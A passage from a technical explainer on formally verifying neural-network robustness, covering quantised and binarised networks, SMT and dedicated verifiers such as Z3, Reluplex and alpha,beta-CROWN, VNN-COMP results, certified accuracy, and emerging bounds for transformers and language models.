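| 1 | 1/2 | 8 | Yes |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | No |
| 3 | 3/8 | 6 | Yes |
| No rounding | 5/16 | 5 | Yes |

Similarly, some MNIST images were robust in the 7-bit network but had counterexamples in the 9-bit and 10-bit ones. However, the share of images that were both robust and correctly classified never fell as bits were added. It rose from 69.7% at 6 bits to 91.4% at 9 bits and stayed there at 10. So a designer can expect more bits to help overall, but a proof for one image at one bit width doesn't apply to any other width.

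Gradient attacks are also less reliable at low precision. Giacobbe and colleagues tried one that found a counterexample for every vulnerable image in the 10-bit network but missed about a tenth of the vulnerable images in the 7-bit network.

### A harder problem, and a faster encoding

*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* proves that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard when the claim about the output may use bit-vector operations. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. It includes all of NP and, most researchers believe, harder problems.

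The proof depends on very wide numbers. A query gives the width of its numbers in binary, so a few digits can specify a width of 2ᵏ bits. One such number can hold a complete truth table, with an entry for every combination of k true-or-false values. This lets a small network encode logic puzzles that alternate between "for all" and "there exists", the standard PSPACE-complete problem.

A robustness query on an MNIST classifier with 8-bit numbers is in NP because the width is fixed. A counterexample takes up only 784 bytes, and running the network checks it quickly. The paper notes that its result allows bitwise operations on whole numbers, while users normally need only to compare scores.

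The paper also makes the encoding faster in three ways:

- Interval bounds show which cases of the activation function can't occur, and the encoding leaves them out.
- The same bounds show how many bits each sum really needs.
- Multiplications share work. If the formula already contains 3x, it can get 6x by shifting the digits one place to the left.

The test network had the same layers as before and used 6 bits, but it was trained with the rounding taken into account. Here ε is measured in steps of the integer input. Both columns show results from Boolector with the SAT solver CaDiCaL.

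| ε | Solved with the earlier encoding | Solved with the new encoding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.9% | 100% |
| 2 | 20.2% | 94.9% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 74.0% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 55.7% |

Among the queries that finished, the median time fell from 2,798 seconds to 5. Nearly all of the gain came from the interval bounds. The new encoding solved 318 queries, but only 88 without the simplified activation functions. It still solved 315 without the narrower sums and 316 without the shared multiplications. A Z3 user could add the same bounds to a bit-vector query, though Boolector seems the better choice for this kind of problem, given Z3's earlier timeouts.

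### Binarised networks

Binarised networks go further and allow only −1 and +1 for most weights and activations. A neuron outputs +1 if its sum is at least 0 and −1 otherwise. If the inputs are binary too, the whole query becomes a SAT problem. MNIST pixels are grey, so the first layer still needs arithmetic, but Z3 can write each neuron as two linear cases, much like a ReLU:

(z ≥ 0 and h = 1) or (z < 0 and h = −1).

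Binarization lowers accuracy. The MNIST network in *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (2020), which has six binary blocks, reached 90% accuracy. The paper added support for binarized networks to Marabou and ran robustness queries on 500 correctly classified test images.

These networks can still be hard to verify. Goyal and Dutta (2026), in *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, study what happens when a rectangle covers part of the image. Finding a misclassification is NP-complete if each covered pixel can take its own value, but takes polynomial time if all covered pixels share one grey value. As this shared value rises, each first-layer neuron can switch between −1 and +1 at most once, and later layers change only when a first-layer neuron does. With 32 first-layer neurons, there are at most 32 switching points and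 33 intervals between them, so 65 runs of the network cover every grey value for one position of the rectangle, without a solver.

### Trusting an unsat answer

A bug in the solver can also produce a wrong unsat answer. *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024) points out that the usual benchmarks don't include the correct answers. If one verifier wrongly reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, the mistake can go unnoticed. The paper's own benchmark therefore contains queries with hidden counterexamples.

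A Z3 user can run a small version of this test by finding a misclassified image with a gradient attack and setting ε just large enough to include it. If Z3 then returns unsat, the solver or the encoding is wrong, unless rounding error caused the misclassification. Passing the test doesn't show that the next unsat answer is correct.

A proof that a separate program can check gives stronger evidence. *Picid* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) combines CaDiCaL with Marabou in a loop like the one Z3 uses. CaDiCaL chooses cases for the ReLUs and Marabou checks the arithmetic. When the answer is unsat, Picid writes a complete proof in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers, and an independent checker, Carcara, verifies it.

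Marabou searches with floating-point numbers, which is fast but can produce wrong results. For the proof, Picid uses the multipliers Marabou found for each contradiction to add up the inequalities again in exact arithmetic. If the multipliers fail a first test, Picid marks that step as a "hole", which another solver still has to prove. Carcara, which checks the proof, also uses exact arithmetic. Rounding errors in the search can therefore cause delays or leave a proof incomplete, but a complete proof that passes the check doesn't depend on them.

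The proofs also speed up the search. Picid adapts an earlier algorithm for minimising proofs, which removes every constraint that isn't needed to derive the contradiction. The case choices that remain form a shorter learned clause.

Isac and colleagues tested Picid on four sets of networks, including MNIST classifiers with two or four hidden layers of 256 neurons. More than 99.9% of the proofs passed the check. Picid gave one wrong answer, and the proof for that answer showed which steps could have caused the error. Carcara checks the query it receives, so it would not catch a mistake in the encoding. The query also describes a network that computes with real numbers, so even a fully checked proof needs the extra margin before it applies to the running program.

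## Solvers built for neural networks

Dedicated verifiers answer the same robustness query as Z3, but each replaces some part of Z3's method. Reluplex delays splitting ReLUs into cases, Planet and mixed-integer solvers bound the values of ReLUs whose case is still undecided, and most leading verifiers use bound propagation instead of simplex. Nearly all use floating-point numbers instead of exact fractions.

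### Reluplex: repair first, split later

Z3 chooses a case before simplex runs, whereas Katz and colleagues built the ReLU into simplex itself in their solver, Reluplex. Each neuron still has a sum z and a value h, but h may differ from max(0, z) during the search. Reluplex first brings every variable within its limits. It then picks a neuron where h and max(0, z) differ and changes either h or z to make them equal. This change can push another variable outside its limits, so Reluplex alternates between the two steps.

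Their own example has one input x, two hidden neurons and one output y:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), y = h₁ + h₂

The query asks for an x between 0 and 1 that makes y at least 0.5.

| | x | z₁ | h₁ | z₂ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output brought within its limits | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First ReLU repaired, equations restored | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

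In the second row, h₁ is 0.5 although z₁ is 0. Reluplex raises z₁ to 0.5, which forces x to 0.5 and z₂ to −0.5. All the constraints then hold, so Reluplex has found a solution without choosing a case for either neuron.

Some neurons violate their ReLU constraints again after every repair. Once Reluplex has repaired the same neuron five times, it splits the query into two cases, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive. Katz and colleagues chose the threshold of five by experiment.

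Reluplex also tightens the bounds on its variables as it searches, which can fix more neurons as active or inactive. After it had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, the tighter bounds often fixed all the others. In a network with 300 ReLUs, that means about 30 splits along one branch of the search.

The third change was to use floating-point numbers. After every 5,000 pivots, Reluplex puts its current values into the original equations and adds up the errors. If the total exceeds 0.000001, it rebuilds its equations from the originals. Most experiments needed no more than two rebuilds. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this check increases confidence but does not guarantee soundness.

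Z3 solved none of the eight aircraft queries, while Reluplex took 93 seconds for one and between 2 and 9 seconds for each of the others. All eight had solutions, so these times don't show how fast Reluplex proves that a property holds. Proof times come from a separate test of local robustness, which used one of the aircraft networks, five input points and five values of δ, the largest change allowed to each sensor input (0.01, 0.025, 0.05, 0.075 and 0.1).

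| Point | Largest δ proved robust | Smallest δ with a counterexample | Time for all five queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 1,064 s |
| 2 | 0.1 | none found | about 7,400 s |
| 3 | 0.1 | none found | 1,452 s |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 2,810 s |
| 5 | 0.1 | none found | 20,462 s |

Reluplex finished all 25 queries, but the proofs took much longer as the box grew. For point 5, the time rose from 6 seconds at δ = 0.01 to 221 seconds at 0.025, 1,331 seconds at 0.05 and 14,560 seconds (about four hours) at 0.1.

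These networks have only five inputs. On MNIST, fewer than half of Carlini and colleagues' searches with Reluplex finished.

### Limits for undecided ReLUs

Ehlers's Planet, also from 2017, uses a SAT solver to choose the cases, as Z3 does. Unlike Z3, it bounds every undecided ReLU with a triangle of linear constraints, so linear programming can reject a choice of cases while many neurons are still undecided.

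Mixed-integer solvers get the same benefit from the big-M encoding, and they can also minimise the margin, using a method called branch and bound. The solver first lets each ReLU's 0-or-1 unknown take values in between, which gives a lower bound on the true margin. If this bound is positive, there is no counterexample. Otherwise the solver sets one of the unknowns to 0 and then to 1, and repeats the calculation for each case.

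Tight limits matter a great deal. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* first computes limits with fast interval arithmetic, then uses linear programming only for neurons that are still unstable. Limits fitted to each neuron probably help to explain why its solver handled 48,064 ReLUs, while Gurobi, with the same very large constant for every neuron, failed on most of the aircraft queries. But the networks differ too much for a clean comparison.

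### Bounds instead of simplex

α,β-CROWN also uses branch and bound, but for most networks it replaces the linear program with bound propagation. The two-input network from the worked example is enough to show one bounding step. With ε = 0.09, x₁ lies between 0.71 and 0.89, and x₂ between 0.21 and 0.39. The first neuron is always active. The second neuron's sum, z₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1, lies between −0.08 and 0.28, so this neuron is unstable. The verifier needs a lower bound on the margin, h₁ − h₂ − 0.2.

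1. It replaces h₁ with x₁ − x₂.
2. A large h₂ lowers the margin, so it replaces h₂ with the upper edge of the triangle, 0.778(z₂ + 0.08).
3. It writes z₂ in terms of the pixels, which gives margin ≥ 0.222x₁ − 1.778x₂ + 0.516.
4. It puts in the smallest x₁ and the largest x₂, because their coefficients are positive and negative. The result is −0.02.

In a deeper network, the verifier repeats the substitution layer by layer until only pixels remain, without any search. For the 784-32-10 classifier, once the ranges of the hidden neurons are known, the substitution takes about 25,000 multiplications. A single pivot in Z3 takes roughly as many, but the substitution uses ordinary floating-point numbers instead of long fractions.

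A lower bound of −0.02 does not prove robustness, so the verifier splits on the second neuron. If the neuron is active, h₂ = z₂ and the margin is 0.8 − 2x₂, which is at least 0.02. If it is inactive, h₂ = 0 and the margin is x₁ − x₂ − 0.2, which is at least 0.12. Both bounds are positive, so the network is robust.

The bound of 0.12 is lower than necessary because it comes from the image (0.71, 0.39), where the neuron's sum is 0.10. The neuron is active there, so the image doesn't belong in the inactive case. The β in the verifier's name stands for a multiplier that takes the split into account. In the inactive case z₂ is never positive, so adding βz₂ to the margin, with β at least 0, never raises it. A lower bound on the new expression is therefore also a lower bound on the margin. With β = 1, the expression becomes 2x₁ − 1.2, which is at least 0.22, the true minimum for this case.

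The α stands for a similar choice. If a neuron's value raises the margin, the verifier needs a lower limit on h, and the line h ≥ αz is valid for any α between 0 and 1. According to the developers' description, reproduced by Ladner and colleagues, the verifier improves its bounds by gradient ascent, the same kind of step-by-step adjustment that trains a network.

The β multipliers serve much the same purpose as the multipliers in a Farkas certificate. Simplex has to run until it finds a contradiction, but any permitted α and β give a valid bound, apart from rounding error, so the verifier can stop adjusting them as soon as the bound is positive. The calculation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which a graphics processor (GPU) can run for many branches at once. Simplex is harder to speed up this way because each pivot depends on the previous one.

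Bounds alone don't produce counterexamples, so verifiers of this kind usually also run a gradient attack. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can also pass its bounds to a mixed-integer solver. Newer versions add cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that may involve several neurons. The verifier derives some of these from branches it has already explored, which partly makes up for the lack of learned clauses in ordinary branch and bound.

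### NeuralSAT: Z3's loop with a different arithmetic solver

NeuralSAT keeps Z3's DPLL(T) loop, including the learned clauses. To check each choice of cases, it uses bounds on the network's values and linear programming instead of exact simplex on the full set of equations.

This largely removes the problem with undecided ReLUs. If the bounds show that the score for 7 stays highest whenever neurons 3, 8 and 17 are all active, NeuralSAT can learn a clause about these three without deciding whether each of the other 29 is active.

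NeuralSAT came second in the 2025 verification competition using the same kind of search loop as Z3, which suggests that the loop is not the main obstacle for Z3. Many other verifiers need their settings adjusted for each set of problems, but NeuralSAT's developers ran it without doing this.

### Marabou and joint bounds

Marabou now also runs bound propagation between case splits. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (May 2026) tests whether spending more time on the first set of bounds is worthwhile.

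Triangles bound each neuron separately, which loses information. For example, suppose two neurons have the sums a + b and a − b, where a and b lie between −1 and 1. At a = 1 and b = 0, both sums are 1, so the ReLU outputs h₁ and h₂ are also 1 and add up to 2. The triangles allow each output to reach 1.5, for a total of 3. The joint bound h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 rules this out and is correct for every permitted a and b.

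Computing joint bounds for every group of neurons takes a long time, so the new method picks two or three neurons from one layer and computes joint bounds only for those. It adds four kinds of bound for two neurons and 20 for three. Marabou then continues with its normal bound propagation.

The experiments covered 344 robustness queries on MNIST networks, with ε between 0.02 and 0.08 and a limit of 3 hours 55 minutes per query. The machines had two processor cores and 4 GB of memory. Most of the networks use leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative sums by a small constant instead of setting them to zero.

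| Network | Queries | Marabou | With a few joint bounds | With joint bounds throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 × 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 × 100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 × 28 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and maximum | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| ReLU, products and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 | 27 | 18 |
| All | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |

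Adding a few joint bounds increased the number of solved queries by almost half, but 65 of the 99 extra queries came from a single network. Plain Marabou was faster on many easy queries because they didn't need the extra bounds. The average time for a solved query fell from 751 to 619 seconds, though the two averages cover different sets of queries.

### The annual competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) runs verifiers on rented computers of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150 points, and a timeout earns none. The organisers scale the points so that the best verifier on each set of problems gets 100.

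*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven verifiers. α,β-CROWN came first, followed by NeuralSAT, PyRAT, CORA, NNV, nnenum and SobolBox. No general-purpose SMT solver took part. SobolBox called Z3, but only to read the input limits and to compare estimated output ranges with the claim being checked. It estimates these ranges by sampling and optimisation, so its "unsat" answers are not proofs.

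The 2026 competition ranked 13 verifiers, again without a general-purpose SMT solver. The main track had 3,373 queries in 24 sets, so the highest possible score was 2,400. These were the top five:

| Verifier | Score | Queries solved | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
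| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |

Vibecheck was a new solver that its developers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. It combines several known kinds of bounds with the developers' own branch and bound on a GPU. NeuralSAT lost all its points on two sets of problems because of wrong answers or missing counterexamples. Without these penalties, it would have scored about 1,866 and finished third.

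Verification of the aircraft networks has become much faster since Reluplex. One of the original properties is that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit if the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 of 45 networks, with an average of 2.7 hours and 37,000 splits each, and timed out on the other four. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 aircraft queries within a limit of 116 seconds, and α,β-CROWN solved many of them in about two seconds each. Faster hardware accounts for some of this gain.

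Another set of problems encoded 3-SAT puzzles as ReLU networks with one hidden layer, much like those in the hardness proofs. The largest puzzles had 100 variables and up to 500 clauses. Four verifiers, including NeuralSAT, solved all 100 problems. This doesn't conflict with NP-completeness, since modern SAT solvers can easily solve random puzzles of this size.

### Current results on MNIST

Results from different years are hard to compare because the networks, ε and the training all differ, and the training method can matter as much as the verifier. With a few joint bounds, Marabou took an average of 294 seconds per solved query on the 8 × 100 network at ε = 0.02. The mixed-integer solver from 2017 was faster on a far larger network and a larger ε, but that network had been trained to make proofs possible.

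One set of problems in the 2026 competition contains networks with seven hidden layers of 250 ReLUs, trained in three ways on MNIST and on two sets of colour images. The MNIST version has about 575,000 parameters, more than 20 times as many as the 784-32-10 classifier. The time limit averaged 30 seconds per query. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved 152 of the 180 queries, finding 127 counterexamples but only 25 proofs.

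SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that runs an attack and then bound propagation without splitting, solved 147 of the same queries, including 21 proofs. Branch and bound therefore added very little on these queries. For a quick first test of an MNIST classifier, an attack and one round of bound propagation may be enough.

Another set joins an MNIST classifier to a second network that produces slanted versions of a digit. Verifiers must determine whether the classifier still recognises them. Six verifiers solved all 72 queries and proved 64 of them, with an average time limit of five minutes. These proofs cover only the slanted images that the second network can produce.

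### Larger image classifiers

ε is usually much smaller for colour images. Ladner and colleagues include results for six convolutional networks trained for provable robustness, four of which are in the table. α,β-CROWN could run for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network.

| Images and network | ε | Classified correctly | Correct and proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
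| CIFAR-10, standard width | 2/255 (0.008) | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 2/255 (0.008) | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, standard width | 8/255 (0.031) | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, standard width | 1/255 (0.004) | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has slightly larger ones in 200 classes. At ε = 2/255, the wide network classified more images correctly than the standard one, but α,β-CROWN proved it robust on fewer images and timed out more than twice as often. Part of the drop in proved robustness may therefore come from the verifier's limits rather than the network's.

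The largest network in the competition is VGG16, the photograph classifier with 138 million parameters that DLV also searched. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 queries about it, with an average time limit of 20 minutes per query. The queries range from changing a single pixel value to changing all 150,528, but the result does not mean that VGG16 is robust to visible changes across the whole image.

These solvers can also prove robustness for small transformers. The competition used two, with about 70,000 parameters each, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1/255. With a limit of 100 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 queries and a verifier called ACT proved all 200. ACT's score calls for some caution because ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other problems, and this test would rarely expose a false proof. Its designers had removed nearly all images for which an attack finds a counterexample.

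### What Z3 still offers

A dedicated verifier is the better choice for standard robustness queries on all but very small networks. Z3 remains useful for unusual queries and for checking other solvers.

Suppose an attacker may change at most five pixels and must leave the total brightness of the image the same. In Z3, this takes three more lines, added to a general `Solver()`:

```python
changed = [x[i] != exact(x0[i]) for i in range(784)]
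s.add(AtMost(*changed, 5))
s.add(Sum(x) == Sum([exact(p) for p in x0]))
```

The competition's queries usually describe the permitted inputs as one or more sets of limits joined by "or". The five-pixel condition alone would need about 2.4 trillion such sets, one for every choice of five pixels. With Z3, the user can write the query in a minute and try it on a small network, though Z3 may still take far too long to solve it.

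Dedicated verifiers are catching up in this respect. Version 2.0 of their query format, VNN-LIB, allows nonlinear conditions and several networks in one query. But in 2026, only four verifiers solved any of the problems that compared two aircraft networks. Z3 can also combine a network with integers, bit-vectors and the logic of an ordinary program.

Z3's other advantage is exact arithmetic. α,β-CROWN uses 32-bit or 64-bit floating-point numbers, so rounding could give a bound very close to zero the wrong sign. PyRAT also rounds, but on ordinary processors it accounts for the rounding errors.

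Z3 is also a good independent check because it doesn't use the components that several leading verifiers share. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT all use Gurobi for some calculations, and SuperSimple uses the same bound propagation library as α,β-CROWN. A bug in a shared component could give several of them the same wrong answer. A user can train a network with ten hidden neurons, for example, run Z3 and a dedicated verifier on the same images and values of ε, and investigate every disagreement. If one solver returns a counterexample, running the network on it will usually show which solver is right. Agreement on small networks cannot rule out bugs that appear only in larger ones, but it does test whether both solvers were given the same network, pixel scaling and claim.

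## What a robustness proof says about a realistic model

If Z3 returns unsat for a test image of a 7 at ε = 0.1, and the encoding is correct with a margin that covers rounding error, then the network gives the same answer for every input in the box around that image. How useful this is depends on which images the box contains and what the result implies for images that nobody has checked.

### Certified accuracy

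To evaluate a whole network, researchers run the query on many test images and report the certified accuracy, which is the share of those images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. In an earlier example, Z3 proved 60 of 100 images robust. Local robustness doesn't require the right label, so if the network misclassifies two of those 60, its certified accuracy is 58%. A network that classifies every image as a 1 is robust at any ε, but its certified accuracy is only 11%, the share of 1s in the MNIST test set.

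Some reported percentages exclude misclassified images, which makes them higher. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) reports both kinds and labels each.

Certified accuracy is estimated from a sample of images. With 58 of 100 images certified, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 68%. With 10,000 images, the margin would be about one percentage point either way. Even then, the estimate applies only to new images that resemble the test set, and it doesn't show which of them are robust.

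A user can also run the verifier on a new image. If the proof succeeds at ε, the network gives the same answer for every image within ε of the new one. So if someone had already altered the image by at most ε, the alteration didn't change the network's answer, though that answer may still be wrong.

### Ten training runs, ten different results

Certified robustness can vary widely between networks that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random choices in training. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small residual networks on MNIST and stopped training each one when it reached 99.4% test accuracy. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per image.

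| ε | Average share proved robust | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

Certified robustness differed by up to 83 points between the best and worst seeds. The standard deviation in accuracy was only 0.057 points, so accuracy was almost no help in detecting these differences.

The spread between seeds looks larger because they were tested at ε = 0.007, where the curve is steepest. The average falls by about 30 points for each 0.001 added to ε, so a standard deviation of 29 points corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.001 in ε, or a quarter of a grey level. The seeds therefore differ moderately in how large a change they withstand, though the difference in percentages still matters to a user who needs proofs at exactly 0.007.

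Le and Cao also looked at 11 papers on improving certified robustness. The largest gains in these papers ranged from 2 to 10 points, and none came with a confidence interval. The lack of intervals is a good reason to ask for results from several seeds, but it doesn't show that the gains are due to chance. The ten MNIST networks had no special training for robustness, and networks with such training may vary less.

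Choosing the best seed worked well on MNIST. When Le and Cao split the 100 images into halves, the networks' results on the two halves had a correlation of at least 0.97. On a NASA dataset of frost on Mars, the correlation ranged from 0.31 to 0.83, depending on ε. Le and Cao consider it unsound to select a seed after verification. Someone who deploys only the selected network can still rely on its proofs, but should measure its certified accuracy on fresh images.

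### Every classifier has boundaries

No useful classifier can be robust at every image. If we turn an image that the network classifies as a 7 into one that it classifies as a 1 in ten equal steps, no pixel changes by more than 0.1 per step. The class must change at some step, and the images before and after that step differ by at most 0.1 at any pixel, so neither is locally robust at ε = 0.1. The same argument works for a smaller ε with more steps.

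A decision boundary does no harm if it runs through blends of a 7 and a 1 that nobody would write. Even the closest two MNIST test images differ by 0.33 at some pixel, so at ε = 0.16 the boxes around test images don't overlap. A network could therefore be correct and robust on the whole test set at that ε.

At ε = 0.5, every image's box contains the grey image in which all pixels are 0.5. The network assigns that image a single class, so it can be robust only on images of that class.

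### Changes that the box misses

The input box stands in for "all images that look the same to a person", but it leaves out many such images. Here is one row of pixels across a vertical stroke, with two changes that hardly affect how the digit looks:

| Stroke | Pixel values |
|---|---|
| Original | 0, 0, 0.3, 1, 1, 0.3, 0, 0 |
| Moved right by one pixel | 0, 0, 0, 0.3, 1, 1, 0.3, 0 |
| One pixel thicker | 0, 0, 0.3, 1, 1, 1, 0.3, 0 |

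Both changes alter some pixel by 0.7, so a box needs ε = 0.7 to include them, and that box also contains the plain grey image. Rotating a 20-pixel-tall digit by 6 degrees causes the same problem, because it moves the top and bottom by about one pixel. A proof at ε = 0.1 therefore doesn't cover any of these changes.

Separate queries can cover some of them. Shifts of up to two whole pixels in each direction produce only 25 images, so running the network on all of them is enough. For a sideways shift by a fraction t of a pixel, each pixel can be a blend of its old and new values:

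x = (1 − t)·x0 + t·x1, with 0 ≤ t ≤ 1

Here x0 is the original image and x1 is the image shifted by one pixel. Both are constants, so the query is linear and its only free input is t. Each of the 32 hidden neurons in the 784-32-10 network switches at most once as t grows, as with the grey rectangle on binarised networks, so there are at most 33 activation patterns. Blending a digit with a thickened copy works the same way, but the pixel values in a rotated image don't depend linearly on the angle.

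### Changes that the box should not include

A large ε creates the opposite problem. A 4 with an open top becomes a 9 if a stroke closes the gap. At ε = 0.1, pixels in the gap can rise to 0.1 while the existing strokes stay at 0.9 or above, so the new stroke is barely visible. At ε = 0.4, pixels in the gap can rise to 0.4 and the existing strokes can fall to 0.6. Many people would probably read the result as a faint 9, but local robustness requires the network to still classify it as a 4.

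*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) uses a verifier to sort an image's pixels into three groups: those that can change without affecting the class, those for which it finds a change of class, and those it can't decide. On one MNIST test image, at ε = 0.25, the pixels in the second group covered a small area and suggested an easily recognisable transformation of the digit. The new class may be a reasonable reading of an image altered in this way, so users should look at counterexamples before counting them as errors.

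### Objects on a runway

Airbus's runway object classifier is an applied case in which the verified changes correspond to real conditions. It uses about 8,000 ReLUs to sort 32-by-32-pixel greyscale images into aircraft, vehicles, people and empty scenes. The images come from video that Airbus recorded on 400 flights. The network classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly (85.3%). It was a prototype that Airbus did not intend for real use.

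Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, used Marabou to check three kinds of change:

- **Noise:** each pixel changes independently by up to ε, as in the usual input box.
- **Brightness:** every pixel changes by the same amount b.
- **Contrast:** every pixel's distance from a fixed grey level is multiplied by the same factor c.

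An extra layer in front of the network computes the altered image from the brightness b or the contrast c, so Marabou needed no new features. One query can vary noise and brightness together, but not noise and contrast, because that would require multiplying two unknowns.

Each query could take up to 6.25 hours, and each image up to 80 hours. Elboher and colleagues saved time by applying each proof to smaller changes and each counterexample to larger ones, which settled 59% of the noise and brightness queries without running the verifier.

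The classifier was considerably more sensitive to noise than to brightness or contrast. This is partly due to how the perturbations are defined. The noise box at ε = 0.1 contains every brightness change of up to 0.1, so a network can never tolerate more noise than brightness change on this scale.

The percentages for noise and brightness cover only 1,097 images, because the analysis timed out on 48 other correctly classified images. A result of 50% on this scale would correspond to a certified accuracy of about 41%.

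According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), initial guidance from European and US aviation regulators asks for evidence that a model is stable across its whole operational design domain, meaning all the conditions in which it may operate, including rare ones. This requires evidence about much more than selected images. The paper concludes that formal verification can give strong guarantees for selected properties, but that nobody has used it to show that a network agrees with a complete control policy on every input.

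Some later work verifies far smaller networks. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) applies Marabou to two networks that detect anomalies in a space application. Each has one layer of ten neurons, and Marabou always reaches a definite answer.

### From small classifiers to transformers

Z3 is practical for networks with tens of neurons. Dedicated verifiers can prove some properties of much larger networks, such as the MNIST network with about 230,000 ReLUs that De Palma and colleagues tested. But a language model with 70 billion weights and biases has almost three million times as many as the 784-32-10 classifier, which has 25,450.

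Language models are also harder to verify because they are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as words or parts of an image, and represents each one as a list of numbers. Its attention layers compute a score for every pair of tokens by multiplying numbers that all depend on the input. Softmax then turns the scores into weights for averaging information from the tokens. Linear real arithmetic can express neither step, so Z3's exact method for ReLU networks doesn't apply. Verifiers for transformers usually approximate these operations with simpler upper and lower bounds.

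Suppose q and k both lie between 0 and 1. Their product is then at most q and also at most k, so it is at most any blend of the two:

qk ≤ (1 − α)q + αk, with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, adjust α separately for each product to tighten the final bound. For transformers with up to six layers that classify reviews as positive or negative, they tried to prove that the label stays the same when the numbers representing one word change by a limited total amount. On six-layer models, their better method proved this for changes up to 3.6 times as large as an earlier method could handle, but each search took 11 to 16 minutes on average.

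Every point in a pixel box is at least an image, but there may be few points near a word's representation that correspond to meaningful words. A proof for a small region around that representation might therefore not cover a single synonym.

Even on MNIST, attention is difficult to verify. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi cut each digit into 16 patches and treated them as tokens. Their method takes a range for each attention score, computed in earlier steps, and finds the exact worst case of the softmax-weighted average within those ranges. With K tokens, it compares only K + 1 combinations of extreme scores instead of 2ᴷ.

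| Task | ε | Proved with standard bounds | Proved with the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| All ten digits | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| All ten digits | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

These rates count only images the network classified correctly. The method is exact only for the softmax step, and the ranges it starts from may still be loose.

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, November 2026) calculates guaranteed bounds for all 144 attention heads, the units that carry out attention, in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Each bound limits how far a head's output can move in a chosen direction when its input tokens change slightly. The bounds are typically four to twenty times tighter than those from bound propagation. They apply to each head separately, so they don't prove anything about the text that the whole model writes.

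Ataei also proves that the products, rather than the softmax, make the problem hard. An algorithm can find the exact worst case in polynomial time if the token whose attention is being computed (the query) stays fixed, but the problem is NP-hard even with two tokens if the query can vary within a box.

### Probabilities for a single prompt

Another approach fixes the prompt and bounds the probability that the model gives an acceptable reply. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) does this for models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Its program builds a tree of possible replies, always extending the most probable unfinished one, and passes each finished reply to an automatic checker. If replies with a total probability of 0.70 have passed, 0.10 have failed and 0.20 have not been checked, the probability of an acceptable reply lies between 0.70 and 0.90.

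The checker might search for private data, look for insecure code or rate toxicity. With the same budget, the program showed that up to 7.6 times as many prompts were risky as a method based on random sampling did. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) steers a similar search towards harmful replies. It gives only a lower bound on the probability of harm, which can show that a model is unsafe on a prompt but never that it is safe.

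These methods can handle large models because they run the model instead of reasoning about its weights. Unlike local robustness, which covers many inputs, they cover many possible outputs for one input, so changing one word of the prompt requires a new calculation. Wadhwa and colleagues also stress that their guarantee is relative to the checker, so a harmful reply counts as acceptable if the checker accepts it.

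According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), SMT solvers can so far be applied only to small networks, and fully defining robustness for text is an open problem. The paper predicts that verifying individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters.

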